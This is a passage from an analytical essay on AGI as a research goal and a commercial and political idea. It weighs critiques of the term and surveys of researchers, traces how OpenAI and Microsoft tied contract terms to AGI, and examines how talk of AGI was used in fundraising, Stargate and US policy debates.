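
Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that every problem in the paper's section on bad science "exists independently of AGI", although the vague language of AGI makes these problems much worse. The same is true of the other traps, and most of the examples are in the paper.

| Trap | Example without AGI | What the goal of AGI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | "Fairness" in AI, for which researchers have proposed incompatible formulas | A whole field seems to share one aim |
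| Bad science | Papers that report a model's accuracy but test no clear hypothesis | Almost any result can count as progress |
| Value-neutrality | Purely statistical definitions of human intelligence | Choices about work and power look like engineering |
| Goal lottery | The industry's bet on expert systems (programs that follow hand-written rules) while neural networks were out of favour | Money and publicity go to whatever looks like AGI |
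| Generality debt | "Holistic" benchmarks that bundle unrelated tasks | Developers can leave hard decisions to a future system |
| Exclusion | Image software that mistook Black people for gorillas | Companies claim to replace experts whom they haven't consulted |

Generality debt is the most closely connected with AGI, because people can only postpone a decision in this way if they expect a system that can do almost anything. The goal lottery is much less closely connected. The long neglect of neural networks happened decades before AGI became a popular aim, and another method could be neglected in the same way even if everyone stopped using the term.

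Researchers also chase benchmark scores in areas of machine learning that don't aim at AGI. They competed for years over image recognition and translation, which nobody considered AGI, because a top score helps a paper or product get noticed. But the goal of AGI may influence which scores companies advertise. OpenAI may have highlighted Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 partly because the benchmark has "AGI" in its name, though any company would want to advertise a score that high.

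### Has the goal narrowed research?

To find out whether the goal of AGI does harm, researchers would have to compare what happened with what would probably have happened without it. Suppose the share of papers stating a testable hypothesis fell from 40% to 30% at laboratories that adopted AGI as their goal, and from 40% to 33% at similar laboratories that didn't. About 7 points of the drop would probably have happened anyway, and the goal might explain the other 3. Researchers could make the same comparison for grants and computing time, to see whether they moved away from other topics.

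No study of this kind seems to exist, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues present no data of their own. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026), which cites their paper, concludes that position papers change a field's direction when they give others something concrete to build on, test or dispute. The six traps are concrete enough to dispute, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't say how to measure them.

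Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence about the variety of research topics in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, which analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in five disciplines. They compared the words and technical terms in pairs of papers, scoring each pair from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (no overlap). The yearly average barely changed in physics and mathematics. In computer science it fell at a nearly constant rate from 2015, meaning papers became more alike, though the fall seems to have slowed slightly since 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the trend to the field concentrating on areas such as deep learning and generative AI.

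If popular enthusiasm for AGI were the main cause, the trend should have become steeper after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but it didn't. The goal of AGI could still have had an effect earlier, since DeepMind was pursuing it throughout this period and did much to popularise deep learning. The measure also can't distinguish shared methods from shared goals. Two papers that use the same kind of neural network, one to find tumours and the other to translate poetry, will have many technical terms in common.

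*A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) suggests that the influence of companies, rather than the goal of AGI, may have narrowed the field. It found that the range of topics widened as deep learning spread, then levelled off and perhaps began to shrink. Companies concentrated on a narrower set of techniques than universities and public bodies did, and elite American universities that worked closely with companies were comparatively narrow too. These trends began before LLMs made the term AGI widely known.

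Industry's influence on AI research has grown. According to *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), 70% of new PhDs go into industry, and companies built all ten of the largest models of 2023. Companies also have far more computing power than universities, as well as large private datasets. With these resources, a company that only wanted to sell advertising would have good reasons to concentrate on deep learning, whatever it thought about AGI. Commercial interests and the goal of AGI could both explain the focus on deep learning if investors pay for the computing power because they expect AGI, but showing that would require evidence about why they invest.

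For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024. A majority thought that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities. Researchers who considered AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Only 2% of them named hype as their greatest worry, compared with 10% of those who did not believe AGI was inevitable. Beliefs about AGI are therefore associated with different views on how research should proceed, but the survey doesn't establish which causes which. Researchers may also think that AGI is inevitable without wanting it.

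The same survey gives little sign that researchers share the concern about exclusion. Only 0.1% of respondents named the public's lack of involvement as their main worry. They could name only one, so many more may care about it somewhat. We would also expect such a low figure if exclusion really has become normal.

### Specific results from general-purpose models

Mathematics provides the best counterexample to the paper's argument. Salvaggio asked in 2025 why researchers don't design technologies for specific, narrower problems instead of waiting for the right AGI. By the end of 2026, general-purpose models from companies that pursue AGI had contributed to proofs about the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes equations. Nobody had solved these problems with a system designed for them, so the general approach has worked, at least in mathematics.

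However, the mathematicians who used these models had specific goals. Alpöge wanted to prove a particular conjecture, and a computer could check the proof. This is close to what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend, except that the tool was general. Their argument for specific goals doesn't require specialised tools, so the success of general tools doesn't refute it.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case because everyone agrees on what counts as a proof. People using a general-purpose model to improve a city's schools first have to decide whether they care most about exam results, happiness or equal opportunities. The model's generality doesn't settle that choice, and a warning about generality debt is most useful in cases like this.

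A critic could also say that companies would have achieved more by dividing the same money and computing power among many projects. That may be true, but we can't observe the alternative. DeepMind, whose founders wanted to build AGI, also produced AlphaFold, which does one specific job. This makes it harder to argue that a company pursuing AGI can't pursue other goals.

Neither critics nor defenders can easily show which results the goal of AGI has caused. The companies might have built the same models to sell software even if nobody had mentioned AGI. If so, the goal is not responsible for the proofs or the narrowing of research. Anyone who blames the goal for what AGI companies do badly should also credit it with what they do well, unless there is evidence that it caused only the bad results.

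### What AI researchers said in 2025

Critics of AGI as a research goal often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About 20% were students, and 53% were in North America.

According to the report, 77% of respondents gave priority to designing systems with an "acceptable risk-benefit profile", and the other 23% to "the direct pursuit of AGI". Most respondents (76%) also thought that "scaling up current AI approaches", which means training bigger models with more data and computing power, was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

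These percentages may be based on far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. For instance, slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. People who chose the AGI questions may also have had stronger opinions about AGI than those who skipped them.

Salvaggio takes the 77% who chose an acceptable balance of risk and benefit as apparent support for the view that AGI distracts from better-defined goals. But such a balance is a condition that any system could meet, including an AGI, and it isn't a well-defined research goal either. Someone who wants AGI, but only if it is safe, could easily choose that answer.

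Other answers suggest that many respondents did think this way. TechSpot reported that 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms were in place. If the same people answered both questions, at least 47% (77 + 70 − 100) put the balance of risk and benefit first and also opposed the halt. In addition, 82% thought that AGI should be publicly owned if private companies develop it, which is a view about who should control AGI, not whether to build it.

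The result on scaling is even weaker evidence about whether AGI is a good goal, since a goal can be worthwhile and still need new methods. It is also an opinion from early 2025, and experts' expectations about AI have become outdated quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes another 2025 survey, which asked for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems with a $1 million prize each, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter at 30%. Alpöge and Claude proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, fourteen years before the deadline. This is a reason to be careful with other predictions from the same year, although one event can't prove that a 30% forecast was unreasonable.

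No later survey seems to repeat the question about scaling. O'Donovan and colleagues published a survey in March 2026, but they conducted it before the AAAI report came out. In that survey, 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. This doesn't contradict the AAAI result, because someone can expect AGI to arrive by a method other than scaling. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what "AGI" meant.

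The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, provides less direct evidence from a survey of 350 experts on who will be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035. Of these, 46% expected only a few organisations or states to have the ability, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens. The Council suggests that the first group expects scaling to keep working, which would keep development expensive, while the second expects cheaper methods. The experts could have had other reasons for either answer.

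In November 2026, Stanford's AI100, a panel of experts, concluded that scaling was reaching its limits and that the public had had little say in AI (Constantin 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). Its conclusions don't show how many researchers agree. If the panel is right about scaling, companies that want AGI will need ideas from outside their current approach, which would give them their own reason to support the variety of research that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend.

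## How definitions of AGI have been used in contracts and investment

In 2019 OpenAI and Microsoft signed a contract that would end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. They kept some version of this condition until April 2026, and until then the definition of AGI could have determined who got many billions of dollars.

### From a phrase to a profit target

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI when their partnership began. OpenAI said in its announcement that it needed a lot of capital for computing power, and that building a product to pay for it would mean changing its focus. It planned instead to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft was buying rights only to pre-AGI technology, and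 anything beyond that would belong to OpenAI alone.

The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is as open to interpretation as the charter's, and differs only in referring to a single system where the charter refers to systems. On a strict reading, a large collection of specialised programs could therefore satisfy the charter without ending Microsoft's rights.

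Microsoft probably found the AGI clause easy to concede in 2019 because AGI still seemed an abstract question, as Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* points out. Reuters compares the clause to early catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to pass the risk of a hurricane or flood on to investors. Some early bonds were vague about what they covered, and after a 2008 hurricane a reinsurer and its bondholders fought over the wording for five years. Payouts on newer bonds tend to depend on something anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a particular place.

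In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a financial threshold for AGI, but they didn't publish it. The Information reported in December 2024, citing documents OpenAI had given to investors, that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this threshold as an addition to the charter's wording, so a system would have had to meet both conditions.

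The profit target makes more sense as protection for investors than as a test of intelligence. OpenAI had capped their returns, and the target prevented it from declaring AGI and cutting them off before its systems could generate enough profit to pay those returns in full. Microsoft had the most to protect. In January 2023 its president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on a $13 billion investment, GeekWire reported from the trial.

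Under a footnote to the memo, the return would grow by 20% a year from 2025, reaching about $191 billion after four years ($92 billion × 1.2⁴). If the AGI threshold rose with the amount owed to investors, a system that counted as AGI in 2025 might not have counted in 2029.

The words "ability to generate" would also have been hard to apply. OpenAI was losing money and, according to The Decoder, didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. To declare AGI before then, it would have had to persuade Microsoft to accept a profit forecast.

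### The terms since October 2025

OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit business in 2025, and its negotiations with Microsoft were the main obstacle, according to Fortune (2025). The companies reached an agreement in October. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, OpenAI can declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts must then verify the declaration. The announcement didn't say who would sit on the panel or what standard it would use.

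Microsoft also made its position less dependent on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. It secured rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any models built after AGI. Three other terms still depended on AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Until AGI was reached, developers could connect their own software to OpenAI's models only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. And Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

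In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). They still didn't publish the definition, so outsiders couldn't know whether the panel would have to judge economically valuable work, potential profits or both.

Two months later the companies amended the agreement again. OpenAI's payments would now continue until 2030 at the same percentage, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft 2026). Microsoft's licence would still run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud company. Microsoft would stop sharing its own revenue with OpenAI.

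| Agreement | Test for AGI | What AGI would have ended |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | One system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Microsoft's rights to the technology |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors, on top of the charter's wording | Microsoft's rights to the technology |
| October 2025 | Unpublished; OpenAI declares AGI and a panel verifies it | Revenue share, Azure's exclusive position, access to research methods |
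| April 2026 | None in the published terms | Nothing in the published terms |

The April terms appear to be the current ones. Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied, and he is clearly right about the main payments and licences. But the announcement doesn't mention the panel or the research methods, so the smaller provision involving them may still be in the contract.

The new limit on payments partly replaces AGI as the condition for ending them. The Information put the limit at $38 billion, according to GeekWire. OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, and at that rate it would reach the limit after about $190 billion in revenue ($38 billion / 0.2). If AI becomes enormously profitable, OpenAI will still be able to stop paying early, but accountants can determine when it has reached the limit without defining intelligence.

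### Who gained from an early declaration

Before April 2026, OpenAI had a strong reason to want AGI declared early. If it earned $50 billion a year, Microsoft's 20% share would be $10 billion, and OpenAI would save that amount for each year sooner that a verified declaration came. Microsoft would lose the same $10 billion in payments. It owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it might recover up to $2.7 billion through the value of its shares, but it was still better off if AGI was declared late.

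In October 2025, however, Microsoft gained the right to develop AGI itself, with a limit on how much computing power it could use if it did so with OpenAI's technology before anyone had declared AGI. An early declaration would apparently have lifted that limit. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, an article in The Verge, described Microsoft as a new entrant in the race and said the deal put more pressure on OpenAI to reach AGI first.

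Each company's leaders held views on AGI that matched what they stood to gain. According to OODA Loop's summary of a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report, Altman and other OpenAI executives thought they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach it. Microsoft was trying to remove the clause at the time. Reuters noted that Nadella had also dismissed AGI milestones as "senseless benchmark hacking" and said the real test would be 10% growth in the world economy. That standard would have been far harder to meet than outperforming people at most jobs, and would have prolonged the payments.

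OpenAI seems never to have used the clause. Reuters reported that Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI", though people had hardly noticed and the world hadn't changed much. AGI still had contractual consequences then, yet in February the companies described their revenue share as unchanged. Altman risked nothing by making the remark, whereas a formal declaration would have meant convincing a panel of experts and probably a dispute with OpenAI's largest backer.

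When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September 2026, the published terms no longer tied any payment to AGI. He may have felt free to say it because it no longer had legal consequences. But he had also just lost the best financial reason to say it, so he may simply have believed it.

### AGI in fundraising

OpenAI has mentioned AGI to investors from the start, at first as a warning. According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Altman sent Musk a term sheet for a planned for-profit partnership in August 2018. A large purple box at the top contained a warning that investors could lose everything and should think of an investment as something like a donation, because it was hard to predict what money would be for once AGI existed. The warning was prudent, but it also promoted the investment by implying that OpenAI might build something that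 would make money matter less.

Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, called the structure "pretty plain vanilla" and found it hard to reconcile an ordinary for-profit company with talk of a noble cause. His reaction is evidence that an experienced reader could see the commercial side of the plan despite the warning. It is weaker evidence of Altman's motives, and Birchall worked for someone who had been fighting over control of OpenAI.

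By 2026 AGI had reportedly become a condition for receiving investment. Amazon planned to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI*, by Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes, reported that the amount could depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or selling shares to the public. According to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026), Amazon would invest $15 billion at once and $35 billion when OpenAI reached one of the two milestones. Under Microsoft's contract, the investor was to lose rights if AGI was reached, whereas under this one Amazon would invest more.

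The evidence for Amazon's condition is much weaker than for Microsoft's, because it comes from unnamed people who described terms still under negotiation. Amazon later made a securities filing about the deal, but GeekWire found that the public version blacks out the milestone that could oblige Amazon to pay the $35 billion on five business days' notice. The Verge and others guessed that the milestone was AGI. If they are right, there is a written definition of AGI in the deal that the public can't read.

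According to Reuters, Altman told CNBC after the deal that OpenAI was no longer making agreements that would end when AGI was reached, because he saw AGI as a "near-term thing". This is consistent with the reported Amazon terms, under which reaching AGI would trigger a payment.

Statements about AGI also reach investors through the financial press, without appearing in a filing. Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares "AGI Era" With Astra Launch* used Brockman's remark to compare Microsoft and Amazon shares. The article shows how quickly financial writers pick up such claims, but not whether anyone bought shares because of them.

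### Altman and Huang on whether the term matters

In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*). But in an interview that Bloomberg published on 5 January, he said AGI had "become a very sloppy term", because each of the five levels OpenAI used to describe progress would count as AGI to somebody (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman: OpenAI's New Model Passes AGI Threshold*). He hoped the levels would give people something more specific to discuss. The first four are chatbots, reasoners, agents and innovators, according to the enlightenedspectator newsletter. Later that month, Altman was trying to calm rumours on X that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*).

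At a conference held by the software company Snowflake that June, he said that it mostly doesn't matter what AGI is. He said that people define it differently, and that "the same person often will define it differently" (quoted in AI Magazine, 2025). He cared far more about steady progress than about whether people declared victory in 2026 or 2028.

Altman's most quoted remark about the term "AGI" came in August, on CNBC's *Squawk Box*. When the interviewer asked whether GPT-5 brought AGI any closer, he replied, "I think it's not a super useful term" (CNBC report, reposted by Newsio, 2025). He had already called the term sloppy seven months earlier, in the same month that he claimed to know how to build AGI, so his criticism didn't start because GPT-5 wasn't AGI.

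Altman's later remarks are harder to reconcile. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* reported that he thought AGI might have come and gone with little effect on society. A few months later, he told CNBC that AGI was coming in the near term. Both can be true only if the meaning of "AGI" changed in between, and Altman had said that people do change its meaning.

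Jensen Huang of Nvidia told investors on an earnings call that the AGI milestone was senseless, but he also announced publicly on X that AGI had arrived. The statements don't strictly contradict each other, but it is odd to announce a milestone he considered senseless. He also had a financial interest in OpenAI's success, since Nvidia sold the chips for Astra and, according to Reuters, planned to invest $30 billion in OpenAI.

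### Interest, revenue and sincerity

A financial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't make a claim false. A company that says its drug works stands to profit from the claim, and is sometimes right. Reuters notes that when one biotech company buys another, part of the price may depend on whether the US drug regulator approves a treatment by a certain date. The regulator makes that decision, though both companies have a stake in it.

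In 2025 OpenAI's executives thought they were close to AGI and would have gained from declaring it, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, thought they weren't and would have gained from a delay. Both sides had a stake in the answer, yet on any one definition of AGI one of them had to be right, so interest alone can't settle which one was.

Defenders can add that investors pay for products and revenue as well as for hopes about AGI. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. This is real income for Microsoft, but it is less direct evidence of demand for OpenAI's products, because the figure is what OpenAI owed Microsoft, and OpenAI could have paid part of it with other investors' money. At the end of that year, OpenAI still owed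 Microsoft $6 billion.

Microsoft also had ordinary business reasons to invest. According to GeekWire, in a 2022 email, when Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion, Nadella worried that OpenAI might outgrow Microsoft as Microsoft had outgrown IBM, its early partner in personal computers. Someone could have that worry without expecting AGI. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) quotes Nadella's testimony that the investments "worked out well because we took the risk".

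The contracts are the firmest evidence of how companies have used the term. They show that OpenAI and Microsoft tied money and rights to AGI, whatever either company privately thought of the idea. The interviews and posts show only what Altman, Nadella and Huang chose to say in public. Critics who explain why they said it have to infer a motive, as Margaret Mitchell did when she predicted that people would declare AGI because so much money had gone into it. Such an inference can be reasonable, but it is hard to test when the same motive explains opposite statements. Huang's interest in selling chips, for example, could explain him saying either that AGI had arrived or that it didn't matter.

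Private messages are better evidence of sincerity than public statements, and the trial made some public. In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, wrote to Musk that they feared an "AGI dictatorship" and didn't want any one person to have absolute control of it. They weren't addressing customers or the press, so they probably took the prospect of AGI seriously at the time, although they were also negotiating over who would run the company. In the same message they asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?", because they still weren't sure after working with him for nearly two years.

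## How talk of AGI has been used in politics

Companies that expect to build AGI want things from governments such as land, electricity, contracts and freedom from regulation. Critics argue that the promise of AGI helps companies get them, because objections about cost or fairness look petty next to a technology that will supposedly cure cancer. But politicians also have older reasons to help large investors, such as jobs and rivalry with China, so it is hard to tell what difference talk of AGI makes.

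### The Stargate launch

On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, President Donald Trump announced a company called Stargate at the White House. It planned to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres and other infrastructure for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion. Trump spoke alongside Altman, Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle, and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. OpenAI and SoftBank said in a joint statement, *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), that they looked forward to developing AI, "in particular AGI", for the benefit of humanity.

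In the official transcript of Trump's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), only Son and Altman mention AGI. Son said it was "coming very, very soon", and that superintelligence would follow and solve problems people had never thought they could solve. Altman thanked Trump for making it possible "for AGI to get built here". Neither said what he meant by the term, and Fortune (2025) pointed out the next day that it had no agreed definition. Ellison talked about health records and about cancer vaccines that AI could help design for each patient in about 48 hours. Trump's reasons for backing Stargate were American jobs and investment that might otherwise have gone to China.

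Hendrix later described Son as telling Trump to expect AGI within his term, but Son had said he hoped to reach the full $500 billion "within your term". The misquotation gives Son's vague prediction a deadline that someone could hold him to.

Trump promised "emergency declarations" to speed up construction, said the companies could generate electricity at their own sites, and told a reporter he would keep President Biden's order opening federal land to data centres. AGI was probably not the reason for any of this help. The day before, Trump had declared an energy emergency that covered far more than AI, and Biden had made his order before Stargate existed. Builders were also already working on the first ten buildings in Texas. Son did tell Trump that the investors wouldn't have gone ahead if he had lost the election, but Son may have been flattering him.

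Stargate's initial investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment company from the United Arab Emirates. None of the announced money came from American taxpayers, although emergency powers and access to public land are also valuable forms of public support. Data centres built in the hope of AGI can also run ordinary products. OpenAI has since reported that Stargate is ahead of schedule, which is evidence of progress on construction but little evidence about AGI.

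### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI connected AGI to regulation much more directly seven weeks later, when the White House invited proposals for a national plan on AI. OpenAI (2025) wrote that America's AI industry was approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It asked for relief from the 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had already proposed that year. Under its proposal, companies that volunteered to work with the federal government would get protection from liability, including exemption from state rules on the security of the most advanced models, and would find it easier to win government contracts. OpenAI also wanted to remain free to train models on copyrighted material.

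It justified these requests partly by appealing to "freedom of intelligence", which it defined as the freedom to access and benefit from AGI. It named autocratic governments and "layers of laws and bureaucracy" as threats to this freedom. A reader who accepted this framing might see a state safety law as a mild form of dictatorship, when the law could equally be a way to make sure people benefit from AGI.

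OpenAI's requests make just as much sense without the term "AGI". In its public summary of the proposals, OpenAI wrote "AI as it advances" where the submission has "AGI". Google also asked the government to override state rules on advanced AI, which it called a "chaotic patchwork", according to TechTarget. Complying with fifty sets of rules is expensive whether or not anyone is close to AGI.

The prospect of AGI adds urgency to the case against state AI laws, because if a decisive technology is about to arrive, even a short delay could make the United States lose its lead. But this argument also assumes that state laws would cause a significant delay and that being first matters a great deal. OpenAI argued that state laws "could impose burdensome compliance requirements", which is plausible but a much weaker claim than that they would determine who wins the race.

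On 22 May 2025, the US House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing AI laws for ten years (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*, 2025). The ban would have covered far more than laws that might hinder work on AGI, since states also regulate everyday uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants.

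The ban was dropped from the bill. Republican governors and the House Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative Republicans, had joined the opposition to it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, blames its failure on bad drafting and on the Senate's rules for budget bills. Promises of AGI may have helped the ban pass the House, but they weren't enough to keep it in the bill. Trump then signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, and in March 2026 the White House urged Congress to override them while dozens of House Democrats introduced a bill to repeal the order, according to Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026).

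### AGI in official texts

The most explicit official call for AGI came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. The first of its 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, a reference to the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

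The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also beat the sharpest human minds at every task. These are two different standards, since a system as good as a typical person in every domain would meet the first but not the second. The second is far stricter than the definition in OpenAI's charter, which covers only most economically valuable work. It is also hard to reconcile with other definitions lawmakers may have heard. Salvaggio notes that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has suggested counting as AGI any system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million.

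The Commission gave Congress no test for whether AGI had been achieved, whereas the makers of the atomic bomb could check whether a test bomb exploded. Martina and Tong (2024) report in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* that the Commission also gave no specific investment strategy. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. This is a reasonable argument for investing in AI, but it applies to any important advance, including systems that fall far short of the Commission's definition. Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the American military.

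A race also requires both sides to want the same thing. OpenAI's evidence was that the Chinese Communist Party wants to lead the world in AI by 2030. A country could lead by putting ordinary AI into more factories and hospitals than any other country, without trying to build a system that beats people at everything.

Governments can also pursue an AI race without mentioning AGI. The executive order on AI that Trump signed two days after the Stargate launch aims for American "global dominance" to promote prosperity and national security. OpenAI quoted that sentence at the top of its submission and then added its own mention of AGI. Axios (2025) described broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, when neither Congress nor the administration planned much regulation. The Commission's proposal was in line with this existing support.

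The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, cites an older precedent as a warning. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent $1 billion on a Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. The programme failed to meet its own goals. AI Now sees the same mistake in today's faith in ever more computing power. The example also shows that a government can spend heavily on an AI race without any talk of AGI.

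### Accountability, expertise and belief

The critics agree that AGI is a politically useful idea, but they blame it for different things. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender are mainly concerned with accountability. They call AGI a vague term for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and "conveniently also a means to avoid accountability" while technology companies collect private and public money. They argue that the term makes people believe a program that predicts words can take over important social work, and that it lets companies promise future benefits in place of present obligations. Their example is Altman's idea of "universal basic compute", in which everyone would own a small share of access to AGI, much as a basic income gives everyone some money. They doubt that a slice of a supercomputer's time would meet anyone's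 needs.

Some of the critics' evidence is about enthusiasm for AI in general. They cite Governor Gavin Newsom's suggestion that AI could help with traffic and homelessness in California, which doesn't require AGI. Their description of chatbots as proficient at one thing is also out of date, since the same kind of system now proves famous theorems and does paid freelance work. Their complaint about accountability doesn't depend on how capable current systems are. A company could build a very capable system and still use promises about the next one to avoid answering questions about the current one.

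AI Now focuses more on how the promise of AGI changes an argument. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a goal so abstract and absolute automatically takes priority over everything else. Earlier technology companies had to explain how their product would solve a problem, but companies pursuing AGI can say the system will work out the solution once it exists. The argument that another company will build AGI if one doesn't also gives governments an excuse to do nothing.

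AI Now also argues that talk of AGI makes AI specialists seem like experts on everything. Nurses know how a new tool will affect their patients, but stories about AGI transforming work portray workers as passive. To warn against misplaced expertise, AI Now cites researchers' claim that an automated laboratory had discovered over forty new materials. Two chemists then found systematic errors in the analysis. The case shows why subject knowledge matters, but the laboratory was a specialised system, so people can make this mistake even when AGI is not involved.

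Salvaggio has a related worry about democracy. He told Hendrix that some visions of AGI treat politics as a problem to solve, when its purpose is the debate itself. Citizens who disagree about how to share water need a fair way to decide as well as a good plan, and a machine that gave them the plan would bypass that decision. This objection would apply even if AGI worked perfectly.

The journalist Will Douglas Heaven compared AGI to a conspiracy theory in MIT Technology Review in 2025. He argued that belief in AGI persists for some of the same reasons, because the idea is flexible enough to survive failed predictions and offers believers a hidden truth and a hope of salvation. Altman's remark that AGI may already have "whooshed by" fits the point about flexibility well. The comparison explains why people might keep believing in AGI if the idea were false, but it doesn't show that the idea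 is false. Conspiracy theories also seldom have a record like that of AI companies, which publish their results and whose systems have done many of the things that sceptics thought distant.

### Where the idea came from

In a 2024 paper for the journal *First Monday*, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Torres explains in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that the two of them wanted a short name because the group was awkward to discuss without one.

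Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the history as two waves of eugenics. Eugenicists first tried to "improve" the population by controlling who had children, and in the second wave hoped to use genetic engineering and other new technology instead. Transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, links this history to AGI. Some transhumanists came to see superintelligent machines as the way to overcome those limits, or as our successors. Gebru and Torres claim that racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI. They conclude that the movement's systems harm marginalised people and concentrate power, while its leaders talk about safety and benefiting humanity to avoid accountability.

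An idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true or worthwhile. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, and a medical researcher who calculates a correlation isn't endorsing eugenics. An idea's origin can still matter if the values behind it affect what people do now. Gebru and Torres could support the claim that they do by showing, for instance, that companies aiming for AGI build more discriminatory systems than similar companies that don't. That comparison would be difficult, because discrimination is also common in software built for narrow tasks.

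The history of the term only partly fits their account. Goertzel, who helped popularise it, has written a cosmist manifesto, but Gubrud, who used it first, was warning about a new kind of arms race. Globaia, a site that presents the paper's argument for a general audience, adds that many people who work on AI don't know of any connection with these ideologies, and that the paper is about what drives the race to AGI. An engineer can join OpenAI for the salary, so the beliefs of the founders and funders are better evidence for the argument than those of the staff.

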